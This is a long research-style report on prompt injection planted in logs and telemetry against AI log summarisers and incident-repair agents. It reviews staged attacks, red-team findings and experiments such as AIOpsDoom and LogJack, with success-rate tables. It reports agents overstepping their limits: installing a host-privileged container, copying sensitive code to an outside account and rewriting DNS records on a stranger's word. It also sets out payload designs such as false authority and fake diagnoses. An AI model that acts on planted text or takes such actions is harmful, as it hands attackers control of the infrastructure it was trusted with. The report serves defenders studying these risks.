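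### A staged attack on a Kubernetes cluster

None of these cases involved a remediation agent making changes in a company's cloud account. Arrucha (2026), in *Escape from Pod 9*, describes such an attack, which the AI security company Straiker staged in its own laboratory. The target was an invented online coffee shop running on Kubernetes, a system that runs applications in containers (packages that share a host machine but are supposed to stay separate from it). Straiker's remediation agent used a model supplied through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. The attack ran as follows:

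1. The attacker tries to log in to the shop. In place of a username, the attacker submits text laid out like a health alert from OpenTelemetry, a common standard for telemetry. The shop rejects the login.
2. The agent reviews recent failed logins and finds the false alert. The alert claims that a network monitor has stopped working, supports this with three consistent measurements, and proposes installing a replacement.
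3. The agent installs the replacement, which is a container with access to the host machine.
4. The attacker takes control of the host through the container, encrypts the shop's files and replaces its home page with a ransom demand.
5. The agent notices that the shop is down and restarts it several times. The attacker's program restores the ransom page each time for 20 minutes, then shuts itself down as Straiker had planned.

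The payload combined a false report of a broken monitor with a remedy that looked like part of the agent's job, installing a replacement.

Straiker had left out several ordinary protections. The agent could create any kind of container without approval, and the cluster had no admission policy, a rule that rejects dangerous containers no matter who requests them. Such a policy could have stopped the attack at the third step, even though the model had treated the alert as real. Arrucha therefore blames the agent's configuration, not Bedrock or the model. This slightly understates the model's role, since it mistook a stranger's username for an official alert.

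The agent's instructions probably made this easier. Arrucha writes that the agent "finds exactly what the prompt describes", a failed login next to a health record for an unavailable component. The prompt also told the agent to apply the remedy. An agent that already expects this situation needs little persuading, so the demonstration is better evidence of the damage a deceived agent can do than of how easily an attacker can deceive one. A single staged run also cannot establish a success rate.

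Straiker sells protection against such attacks, and its test on one laboratory cluster can't support Arrucha's claim that the same pattern exists in every organisation that uses autonomous agents with access to infrastructure. An operator of Azure SRE Agent, for example, would have to grant it broad write access and remove the approval step to come close to Straiker's setup.

### Evidence from real organisations

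Google Cloud reports that, in recent red-team tests by Mandiant, its security consultancy, attacks through logs gained unauthorised access to cloud resources when someone asked a chatbot to summarise an application log. Mandiant attacks clients' systems with their permission to test their defences. Because these clients use AI for actual work, the results are closer to field evidence than a vendor's laboratory tests would be.

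The attacks used server-side request forgery, an older technique in which the attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server can often reach internal addresses that outsiders cannot, including ones that provide cloud credentials. A chatbot summarising a log could trigger such a request in at least two ways. The model might fetch an address because of text planted in the log, which would be prompt injection. Or the software around the model might fetch the address automatically while preparing or displaying the log, without any mistake by the model.

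Google's published descriptions leave both possibilities open. In a post on its security community site, Google Cloud says that the red teams hid malicious code in chat transcripts and that a server could run it by "summarizing or rendering" the log. Rendering a log requires no language model. Better training could help against prompt injection, but not against software that fetches every address it finds. Limiting which addresses the server can reach would help in both cases. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) argues that the most pressing problems are rarely new attacks specific to AI, and this finding may be an example.

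A log viewer can leak data even when no AI assistant reads the log, so removing the assistant would not make the viewer safe. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a flaw in the page where developers review their applications' past conversations with OpenAI's models. An attacker plants text in data that an application's assistant reads, and the assistant's answer ends up in the log. When a developer later opens the log, the page displays the answer unsafely and private data leaks through the browser. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published it.

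Another Mandiant test shows how an assistant's legitimate permissions can help an attacker, although the testers' instructions did not reach it through a log. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an internal assistant that managed a company's source code. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a key to an outside GitHub account. The assistant then copied sensitive code to that account, which the company's network rules allowed because GitHub was an approved site.

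Criminals have also used prompt injection in real attacks. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant responded in March 2026 to incidents linked to the group TeamPCP, which stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. In July 2025, a release of Amazon's Q code editor extension contained a prompt, inserted by an unauthorized person, with instructions for an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources. That prompt arrived through the software supply chain rather than through logs.

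None of these accounts confirms that a criminal has harmed a company by planting text in its logs. McManus told CyberScoop there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the Grafana flaw in the wild. The closest case to a real attack comes from Tenet Security, which reports that agents acted on false errors it created at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. If the report is accurate, researchers have already made this method work outside the laboratory.

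The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that none has happened. A victim's records might show a strange browser name and, later, an action the assistant was authorised to take, and investigators could easily miss the connection. A misleading summary would be even harder to detect, because the only result might be an alert that an engineer closed too soon.

Case reports are good evidence that an attack path exists, but poor evidence of how often an attack works. One phishing link in one summary proved that a stranger's text could reach Cloud Assist and change its answer. But researchers choose the target and can revise the payload until it succeeds, as Noma did after the model first refused. Failed attempts like the one on OpenClaw are also less appealing to publish, so successes are probably overrepresented. Estimating a success rate requires repeating the same attack many times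 and counting the failures.

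## Experiments on assistants that only summarise or classify logs

Case reports lack repeated tests, but Pandey and Bhujang published some in May 2026. They tested 48 combinations of planted text, task and defence, and counted how often a model that read malicious logs gave an answer that suited the attacker. The model could only return text. The attack succeeded on 96% of the malicious logs in the worst combination and never succeeded in 17 combinations.

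### How the study worked

For each combination, the researchers used 200 synthetic log entries: 120 recorded an attack and 80 recorded ordinary traffic. The attacks included SQL injection, attempts to run commands on a server, and logins with stolen passwords. A program added a payload to one randomly chosen attacker-writable field in each malicious entry. The researchers gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

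They compared four kinds of planted text:

- A direct override openly tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry benign.
- False authority pretends to be a note from someone in charge, such as a security administrator who has already approved the entry.
- Imitated structure pretends to be the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict from an analyst.
- Disguised encoding pretends to be encoded or machine-generated text, in the hope of confusing a keyword filter.

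The "encoded" text was a readable instruction with a misleading label in front, so the test does not show how a model handles text it has to decode.

The researchers defined the injection success rate differently for each of the model's three tasks. For classification, it was the share of malicious entries that the model labelled benign. For summarisation, it was the share of summaries that accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended with a benign verdict that the log contradicted. For remediation advice, it was the share of malicious entries for which the model recommended no action or argued against escalation.

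Each task ran in four defence modes. In the undefended mode, the model received the fields as plain text with a short description of its role. Field marking put each value between tags and labelled the values as untrusted data in the prompt. Scrubbing added a filter that replaced likely injection wording before it reached the model. Constrained output used field marking without the scrubber and restricted the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three pre-written sentences.

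### Which planted text worked

The table gives the injection success rates in percent. It leaves out disguised encoding, which scored 0% in all twelve of its combinations.

| Task | Planted text | Undefended | Field marking | Marking and scrubbing | Marking and constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
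| Classification | Imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summarisation | Direct override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summarisation | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summarisation | Imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Remediation advice | Direct override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Remediation advice | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Remediation advice | Imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

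Direct overrides affected up to 15% of summaries but never changed a label, probably because developers train models to resist that well-known wording. False authority was much more effective in classification, causing the undefended model to miss 68% of malicious entries (82 of 120). Pandey and Bhujang think the false claim changed how much weight the model gave to signs of an attack, which it may still have detected.

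The study has no control group of malicious entries without planted text, so some of the bad summaries could plausibly have been bad anyway. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, cites research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written without human help often left out critical details. Disguised encoding is a rough substitute for the missing control. It never succeeded, which suggests that gpt-4o-mini normally reported the malicious entries, unless the strange text made it more likely to report them.

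### Why summaries failed more often than labels

A classifier makes one decision, while a summariser also chooses which evidence to include and how to express doubt, and text planted in the logs can influence each of these choices. Planted text that imitates a verdict is especially well suited to misleading a summariser because it looks like a conclusion that the summary should repeat.

However, part of the gap comes from how failures were measured. A classification failed only if the model chose "benign", whereas a summary could fail in several ways. Pandey and Bhujang also do not explain how they judged whether a summary had omitted or softened an attack, which is harder to score than a label.

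In the undefended mode, attacks that used imitated structure succeeded in 96% of summaries, but the researchers counted none of the answers as an explicit benign label. A monitor that looks only for such labels would miss nearly all of these failures. To catch them, it would have to compare the summary with the log, for example by checking whether the summary mentions an SQL injection that a conventional detection rule has found.

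The figures may slightly overstate how hard the failures are to detect. The one summary the researchers print from a successful attack describes the entry as "benign", yet their table shows no benign labels for imitated structure in any summarisation mode, so their count evidently excluded that wording. A program that searched the prose for reassuring words might catch some of these summaries, but it would still miss those that left out the attack.

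### The defences and one odd result

Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average success rate fell from 26.6% in the undefended mode to 17.3% with field marking, 13.2% with scrubbing and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages understate what an attacker could achieve, because half of the combinations involve direct overrides or disguised encoding, which rarely worked even without a defence and which an attacker who had read the results would avoid. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from 50.5% to 23.5% with constrained output and a similar 22.5% with scrubbing, so the ranking of the two strongest defences depends on which attacks one includes.

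Constrained output also did worse than field marking alone when the planted text claimed false authority. The model labelled 33% of malicious entries (about 40) benign with constrained output, and 15% (about 18) with field marking alone. Chance would not normally produce a gap this large in samples of this size. Both modes marked the fields and neither scrubbed them, so restricting the model's answer seems to have helped the attacker.

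Pandey and Bhujang note that restricting the output cannot stop the model from reading the false claim. This explains why the restriction might fail to help, but not why it would do harm. They add that a binary choice pushes more decisions towards "benign", but their method lists three labels, including "suspicious". Another possible explanation is that the model sometimes hedged when it could write freely. A hedged answer might not count as a success for the attacker, whereas in the constrained mode the model would have to choose one of the labels. This explanation can't be tested with the published figures.

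A fixed format was far more effective in another experiment. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima (2026) tested whether text planted on a compromised Windows computer could make an AI investigator report that it had found no threat. The experiment used four models and four wordings of the analyst's request, with 50 trials of each combination. When the request laid out the steps and required an answer in a fixed data format with reasons, the attack succeeded in 12% of trials on one model and in none on the other three. With the three looser requests, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. On Qwen3-235B, the attack never succeeded with the fixed format but succeeded in at least 98% of trials with each of the looser requests.

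The two results are compatible. Nakajima used a structured request that specified from the start what the model should examine and required it to give reasons, whereas Pandey and Bhujang describe applying their restriction after the model answers. Nakajima's planted text was also an instruction to write a particular sentence, which did not fit the required format. A payload written for that format might be more effective. "Constrained output" therefore covers designs that can behave very differently, and operators would need to test the exact design they use.

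### Newer models and more realistic logs

The study tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, on synthetic entries. The model had no tools, and no attacker revised the text after seeing the results. Real logs contain cut-off fields and formatting errors that could help or hinder an attack. Results can also transfer badly between models. The researchers built a simulator that imitated an AI analyst using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from the undefended classifier, but the actual figure was 0%. Results for gpt-4o-mini could be just as misleading about a model from late 2026.

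Newer models still appear vulnerable to planted instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that read untrusted data, found no steady improvement in newer or more capable models. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs on GPT-5, 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the user's task and carried out both. The benchmark covers agents with tools, so its rates do not apply directly to assistants that only summarise logs.

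Success rates vary between experiments, but plausible falsehoods have generally worked better than open commands. Choi, Jung and colleagues' *ALIBI* (2026) tested models that judge whether a file is malware. Open commands changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 correct verdicts, but a false story about the file's purpose changed 30. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were harder to fool and mostly lowered the severity or their confidence instead, which can still help an attacker if analysts deal with the most severe cases first. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, an informal test with 18 log events, found a similar pattern in small open models.

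Overrides, which tell the model to ignore its instructions, were also less successful than false claims in tests outside security work. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *LongPIBench* that, on summaries of email threads, false authority succeeded 70% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 21% for overrides. For industrial documents, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports success rates of 74% to 97% for falsified information, depending on the task, and 36% to 58% for overrides. Overrides therefore still work on some systems, and the 0% success rate in the log classification test does not apply generally.

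The closest replication on logs found much higher attack success rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the answer. Without added defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filtering, stronger instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. The earlier study used different attacks and counted different outcomes, so the difference between its 26.6% average and the 83.4% here doesn't mean that newer models are three times as vulnerable.

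Pandey and Bhujang gave the model each log entry separately, which probably favours the attacker. An assistant that reads many entries may never retrieve the planted one, or may give it little weight. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* examined both possibilities with a summariser that searched a collection of logs and gave the relevant ones to a model. The planted text, in the User-Agent field, was meant to make the summary direct analysts to the attacker's email address. The table shows average success rates for five small open models over 2,250 runs.

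| Logs in the collection | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | One entry disguised as a relevant security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the four zero success rates show only that the search never found the attacker's text. In the other two cases, the model read the text every time but did not follow it. Repetition also lowered the success rate in the smallest collection, perhaps because many copies looked like noise. An attacker who repeats the same sentence across dozens of fields could therefore make it easier to find but make the model less likely to follow it.

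More data in the context may make planted text less effective. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), planted text changed 35% to 55% of labels when the system retrieved one reference document, but only 0.6% to 2.4% when it retrieved several. However, that text was in a reference collection rather than in logs, and Liu and colleagues' attacks worked in documents of thousands of words. Volume is also a poor defence because analysts narrow their searches. An engineer investigating one suspicious address may retrieve only ten entries, and most of them may contain text the attacker wrote.

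Tests on companies' own log systems are only starting to appear. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Salesforce researcher Seymour at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes one. Seymour traced which fields that attackers can write to survive collection into a production log system, then tested whether text in those fields could steer the agents that read it. The poster's abstract lists suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the effects but gives no success rates.

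### How a false summary can damage infrastructure

An assistant that only summarises logs can still cause harm if someone relies on a false summary. Suppose an attacker exploits a public website and steals the key it uses to reach its cloud storage. The server logs the request and an alert goes off, but planted text makes the assistant describe the request as a routine test. The engineer closes the alert without replacing the key. Hours later, the key is still valid, and the attacker uses the website's permissions to delete the stored files.

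A false summary can also lead responders to act against the wrong machine. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, planted text made three models report a false source address. One summary of a failed Windows login also named the payroll workstation as the source and recommended checking the false address for signs of compromise. An analyst who believed it might investigate the payroll workstation, or disconnect it from the network, while the real attack continued elsewhere. An analyst who disconnected it would be using legitimate permissions to cause an outage, much as Hardy's compiler used its own permissions to overwrite the billing file.

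Nakajima considered restricting an AI investigator to a role that could not run commands on other machines. The restriction blocked the attacks that relied on such commands, but it did not stop the agent from hiding evidence or blaming a harmless program.

Human reviewers should catch some false summaries, but they have reasons to accept them. Most security alerts do not correspond to threats that need action (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026), so a verdict of "harmless" looks normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The task was annotation, not security work, but an analyst who has to open the raw log to check a summary faces a similar choice.

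*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that analysts may trust fabricated evidence because the assistant's other findings are well supported. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at DEF CON 34, Microsoft researcher Wilson reports that changing one attacker-controlled field could alter an agent's verdict while its reasoning stayed coherent. Wilson recommends monitoring the cases an agent silently closes first, then those it escalates.

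Pandey and Bhujang suggest that an assistant should have to cite the specific fields behind any verdict that activity is benign, and should not recommend inaction unless a program can check the evidence. A citation alone may not help much, since the assistant could cite the field that contains the false claim. The analyst also needs to see that an outsider wrote that field.

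## Experiments on agents that diagnose and repair incidents

An agent that diagnoses and repairs incidents gives an attacker a more direct route to the infrastructure than a summariser does, because its false conclusions can lead to actions. Pasquini and colleagues ran the main experiment on this risk, released as a preprint in August 2025 and later published at the USENIX Security conference. In 180 trials on test applications, the agents they tested proposed the attacker's harmful repair about 90% of the time.

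### The attacker's position

The attacker is an outsider who can reach only the target's public interface. The attacker does not know which model the agent uses or whether an engineer reviews the agent's proposals. The defender is unaware of this kind of attack and does not adapt to it.

The attacker first uses ordinary scanning tools, which often reveal what software a public server runs. The attacker can then choose a harmful change that would look like routine maintenance, such as returning to an older version with a known security hole. The researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, maps the site's pages and forms and plants the payload through failed requests, which usually also trigger an alert. If anyone applies the repair suggested in the payload, the attacker can exploit the resulting weakness.

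The errors are real, and because the attacker caused them, the attacker can write an explanation that fits them. An agent that checks for a surge of "not found" errors will find one, which seems to support the planted explanation.

### Adversarial reward-hacking

Pasquini and colleagues use the term adversarial reward-hacking for their technique of presenting a false cause, followed by a repair that would be reasonable if the cause were true. Unlike an open command, the technique keeps the agent's task the same and supplies a wrong answer to it. The researchers credit a related idea to Zhang, Yu and Yang, who used pop-up windows to mislead agents that operate a computer through its screen.

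The term "adversarial reward-hacking" comes from reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In CyberWire's podcast interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns rewards for collecting dust. The robot could drop the same dust and collect it again indefinitely, without cleaning the house. The robot's designers left that loophole by accident, whereas in adversarial reward-hacking an attacker deliberately puts a shortcut where the agent will find it.

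The comparison is fairly loose because the robot exploits its scoring rule, while the agent accepts a false statement about a server, and nothing in the experiment calculates a reward. Pasquini argues that an agent eager to solve the task accepts the easy answer instead of reading all the telemetry. The agents may instead simply rely too much on log text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which suggest different remedies. Making an agent test several possible causes would help with the first problem, and telling it who wrote each field would help with the second.

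In a separate test with no attacker, the researchers gave one of their agents 12 tasks from the same benchmark, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs but failed all nine in which it had to analyse the cause of a fault. An agent that can't find a cause itself may be more likely to accept one it reads in a log.

Other diagnostic agents also make mistakes without an attacker. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate cloud faults, describes how an agent can create its own misleading evidence by testing a connection on the wrong port, then treat the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident.

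### How the trials worked

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that provides test applications and agents to manage them. They varied four things:

- the application: SocialNet, an online shop called AstronomyShop, or a booking site called HotelReservation;
- the agent framework: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, or Flash, which adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures;
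- the model: GPT-4o in its August 2024 version, or GPT-4.1 from April 2025;
- the harmful repair: adding a malicious source of software packages, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting.

This gives 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times and reinstalled the application on fresh virtual machines before every trial. The agents could read logs, metrics and traces and run shell commands. They had up to 35 rounds, with one action per round, to submit a solution.

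The applications had no faults. An alert went off when the system recorded more than 100 "not found" or server errors within 60 seconds, and the attacker's requests caused those errors. A good engineer would have reported a burst of bad requests and left the software alone. Because there was no real fault to find, the agent had fewer alternatives to the planted explanation than it would during a real outage.

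A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the agent's submitted repair matched the one in the payload. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand, about 10% of the total, and found no mistakes. With a sample of 20, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, but judging whether two repairs match is fairly simple.

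The 90% therefore measures how often agents proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone applied it. Later descriptions sometimes suggest that the agents carried out the repair themselves. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes the attack as steering agents into "compromising their own clusters". The original paper uses similar language and says that in one run the agent proceeds to execute the repair, but the output the paper shows at that point is a written diagnosis and recommendation.

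The difference matters more when an automated system might apply the proposal within seconds than when an engineer might reject it. For example, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-rp7v-4384-hfrp* (2026), the automatic repair feature of k8sGPT, a tool for Kubernetes clusters, turned configuration written by a model directly into a deployment without validating it against the original.

### Success rates

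The preprint by Pasquini and colleagues gives the result of every combination, and adding them up produces this table.

| Setting | Attacker's successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 162 of 180 | 90% |
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| ReAct | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash | 80 of 90 | 89% |
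| Downgrade | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Malicious package source | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Weaker security setting | 53 of 60 | 88% |

The conference paper repeats these percentages, but its chart of failed attacks differs slightly from them. The chart shows 2 failures on SocialNet, 5 on AstronomyShop and 13 on HotelReservation, while the preprint's table has only 11 on HotelReservation. With the chart's total of 20 failures, the success rate would be about 89% overall and 78% on HotelReservation. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which matters little to the main finding because sampling error is larger. If the trials were independent, a 90% success rate in 180 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 94%. The researchers have published their trial logs, so someone could settle the count.

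There were 4 failures on GPT-4o and 14 on GPT-4.1, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The two agent frameworks differed by only two trials. The researchers suggest that the downgrade worked best because it looks most like ordinary maintenance. This is plausible, but the downgrade led the other repairs by only three trials.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that "smarter" models are safer, but their evidence is one pair of models from one company. Even the most resistant combination in their study, Flash with GPT-4.1, proposed the attacker's repair in 37 of 45 trials. The later *INFUSE* benchmark found no steady improvement in newer models.

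The researchers also tested that pairing without an alert. The agent ran on a schedule, was given no information about an incident, and had to look for problems itself. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials across the three applications. According to the paper's text, this test used the downgrade, but the table lists the malicious package source. Either way, the rate is close to the one with an alert, which was 13 of 15 for the downgrade and 12 of 15 for the package source.

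### Why the hotel application was harder to attack

The chart in the conference paper also divides the failed attacks by cause. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of trials.

| Application | Payload did not reach the agent | Agent ignored all or part of it | Agent recognised an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AstronomyShop | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| HotelReservation | 4 | 6 | 3 |

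By these counts, the agents recognised an attack in only 4 of 180 trials. In 9 others, they never read the payload. The attack succeeded in 160 of the 171 trials in which they read it, or about 94%.

Most failures on AstronomyShop happened because the agent didn't come across the planted text. The shop produces a lot of telemetry that visitors can't influence, and the researchers counted only about 5.5 planted records per 100 requests, compared with about 22 for HotelReservation and 75 for SocialNet. (The SocialNet demonstration with 29 records from 120 requests was well below that average, and the paper doesn't explain why.) The attack still succeeded more often on AstronomyShop than on HotelReservation, so the number of planted records can't explain why HotelReservation was the hardest target.

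The form of the text better explains the lower success rate on HotelReservation. An outsider could write only in traces, which recorded nothing from the visitor except the requested web address. Web addresses can't contain spaces or many punctuation marks, so software replaces each one with a percent sign and a short code. A sentence planted in an address becomes a string of words joined by these codes. A model can often still read it, but it no longer looks like a normal explanation of an error. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to this distortion.

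The preprint's results suggest that the distortion mattered mainly for GPT-4.1. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 28 of 30 trials on HotelReservation, the same as on AstronomyShop. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 27 of 30 trials on AstronomyShop but only 21 of 30 on HotelReservation. This fits the researchers' view that more advanced models are better at noticing text that looks broken or doesn't belong in a log.

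Some attacks on GPT-4.1 agents may have failed only because the agents ran out of rounds. The researchers counted a run with no answer after 35 rounds as a failed attack, whether or not the agent had resisted. GPT-4.1 agents averaged between 16 and 29 rounds on HotelReservation, depending on the combination, compared with between 6 and 19 on SocialNet.

In HotelReservation, an outsider could write to only one field in one kind of record, and the text appeared there in distorted form. The attack still succeeded about four times in five. The developers did not design this restriction as a defence, but it resembles a limit an operator might place on what visitors can write in the telemetry. Reducing the number of attacker-writable fields would therefore give limited protection if even one remained readable.

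### Why standard injection texts failed

To test whether the false diagnosis was responsible for the success rate, the researchers replaced it with ten standard prompt injection phrases from public sources. They put each phrase in front of the same kind of harmful repair and planted the text in the same way. They ran each phrase three times on the configuration that had been easiest to attack (SocialNet, ReAct and GPT-4o), with the external safeguards available for the model turned off.

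None of these attacks succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of runs, ignored the text in 42.9%, and ran out of rounds in 3.6%. These percentages correspond to 28 runs, although ten phrases run three times each should make 30. In the same configuration, the false diagnoses had succeeded in all 15 trials. Pasquini told CyberWire that the team started with standard payloads and developed the new technique because those almost never succeeded.

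The comparison is somewhat unfair to open commands, because several of the ten phrases would look absurd in a server log. In one, the writer poses as a student with a thesis deadline, and another is a request for a villain's dialogue in a role-playing game. A stronger comparison would have used a sober instruction that suited the setting, or the repair alone without an explanation. The results show that a false cause works far better than a crude override, but not that every open command fails. *LogJack* (2026) tested commands planted in cloud logs and reports that some models carried them out.

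*TriFleetRCA* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis on Kubernetes, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with an altered runbook (a written repair procedure) that told the model to ignore its previous instructions and delete part of the cluster. The model resisted this openly hostile text. The researchers warn that a subtler version, which presented the deletion as standard practice, would get past their filter, but they did not report how the model would respond to it.

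### One incident on SocialNet

Pasquini and colleagues describe one attack in detail, against a Flash agent using GPT-4o. In the payload, the attacker claimed that pages were missing because the web server was too old to support the site's current encryption, and recommended upgrading the server from an additional package source. Most of this advice looked sound, since upgrading an old server is usually sensible, but the attacker would control the package source and could use it to supply malicious software.

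SocialNet logged this text as the name of a non-existent user, and the agent read it in the web server's logs. The agent concluded that an outdated web server was causing requests that depended on encryption to fail with "not found" errors, and it recommended the upgrade from the attacker's package source. An experienced engineer might notice a technical problem with this diagnosis. When a browser and a server can't agree on encryption, the connection normally fails before the server can report that a page is missing. The researchers also point out that there was no legitimate reason for the log to contain advice on fixing the error.

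The agent also looked up the exact distribution and version number of the web server, which were not in the payload, and added them to its diagnosis. The researchers report that agents often did this, apparently to fit the false cause to the system they were investigating.

These true details could mislead an engineer who reviews the proposal. The engineer might confirm that the version number is correct and take this as support for the whole diagnosis, even though a correct version number doesn't show that the software caused the errors. The rewriting also hides where the idea for the repair came from. The repair looks out of place in the raw log, where it appears inside a username, but the report presents it in the agent's own words, next to facts about the company's systems that an outsider would not usually know.

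The paper does not count how often agents added such details or test whether they make the result more convincing to human reviewers or AI judges. An effect on reviewers is still a reasonable concern, and it matters for the researchers' own advice. Pasquini recommended to CyberWire that people confirm high-stakes operations, but those people would normally see the agent's polished report, not the log line behind it.

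### How far the results extend

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old models, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current model would accept the same false diagnosis. The test applications also differ from a company's real systems. SocialNet has just over twenty services and AstronomyShop just over a dozen. A large company may produce far more telemetry, which would make an agent less likely to retrieve the planted records. Agents failed to retrieve them in some of the AstronomyShop trials. Real incidents also have genuine causes, which an agent might find before it reads the payload.

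The study probably understates the risk in one respect, because AIOpsDoom sent a fixed set of requests and did not learn from the results. The researchers say a newer version adapts its attacks.

The tested agents could run shell commands, which gave them broad powers. Pasquini told CyberWire that agents for IT operations have "admin-level privileges", but some lack them. The standard AWS DevOps Agent, for example, only investigates, so it could recommend the harmful repair, but a person or another program would have to carry it out.

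Assuming an unaware defender was realistic for research systems of the time. *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a 2026 design for investigating intrusions, assumes that attackers can write text that appears word for word in telemetry, and calls this "unusual in this literature". Commercial vendors have begun to acknowledge the problem, and AWS now warns customers about it. Awareness alone may not help much, because Pasquini and colleagues found in the same study that existing injection detectors missed most of their payloads. Removing visitors' text before the agent read it did stop the attacks.

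No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the 180 trials, though the code is public. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites the 90% figure but does not test it. Pandey and Bhujang tested a model without tools, so their experiments can't confirm how an agent with a shell would behave.

In later demonstrations, agents did carry out harmful changes. In the laboratory attack that Arrucha describes, the agent installed the attacker's container. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* summarises press reports of other demonstrations at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. In one of them, Cloudflare, a service that filters traffic to websites, blocked an attacker's request but kept its text in a log. An agent reviewing the log followed instructions in that text and changed the site's DNS records, which tell browsers where to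 find a site, to point to a destination the attacker controlled. These were all laboratory tests. They confirm that an agent can make a harmful change as well as propose one, but they don't show how often a typical deployment would do so.

Reports of harm from prompt injection remain rare. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reviews 199 security incidents involving AI agents of all kinds. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of them on released products, and 76 of those demonstrations used prompt injection. In 27 of the 76, the injection changed systems without authorisation. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, only 2 involved prompt injection and 62 had no attacker at all. Successful injections may be harder to notice than an agent's own mistakes, so the count of 2 could be too low. Operators who let an agent make repairs can so far find more documented cases of damage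 from agents' errors than from planted text.

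## A comparison of eight models given planted commands in cloud logs

Whether an agent runs a command planted in a cloud log depends heavily on the model. In April 2026, Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, gave eight models the same planted commands as part of *LogJack*, a benchmark of prompt injection through AWS logs. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the exact planted command in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none.

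### The planted texts and the test agent

Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in a real AWS account, surrounded by realistic log content. Thirty-two of them contained an attack and ten were harmless controls. The attacks were spread over five kinds of record:

- 13 in CloudWatch, Amazon's service for application logs;
- 6 in error reports stored among configuration settings;
- 6 in the output of automated software builds;
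- 4 in logs from Lambda, which runs small programs on demand;
- 3 in CloudTrail, which records actions in an AWS account.

Most of the attacks aimed to widen permissions, steal data, change settings or create resources. Six tried to make the agent run the attacker's code (remote code execution). Some texts openly announced an override. Others looked like operational notes and cited invented procedures, or split the command across several lines. One disguised text reported a permission failure and gave the "documented" remedy, a command that would grant a production role much broader permissions.

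The controls described realistic errors. Some reported resolved incidents and listed the repairs engineers had already made, which tested whether a model would repeat them.

The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. Shah's test program intercepted every command before it ran and checked whether it was dangerous. The program also passed the text through commercial filters, which recorded their results but blocked nothing. A run lasted up to eight turns and ended early if the model issued a dangerous command.

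Shah compared three system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model:

- The active prompt said that the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
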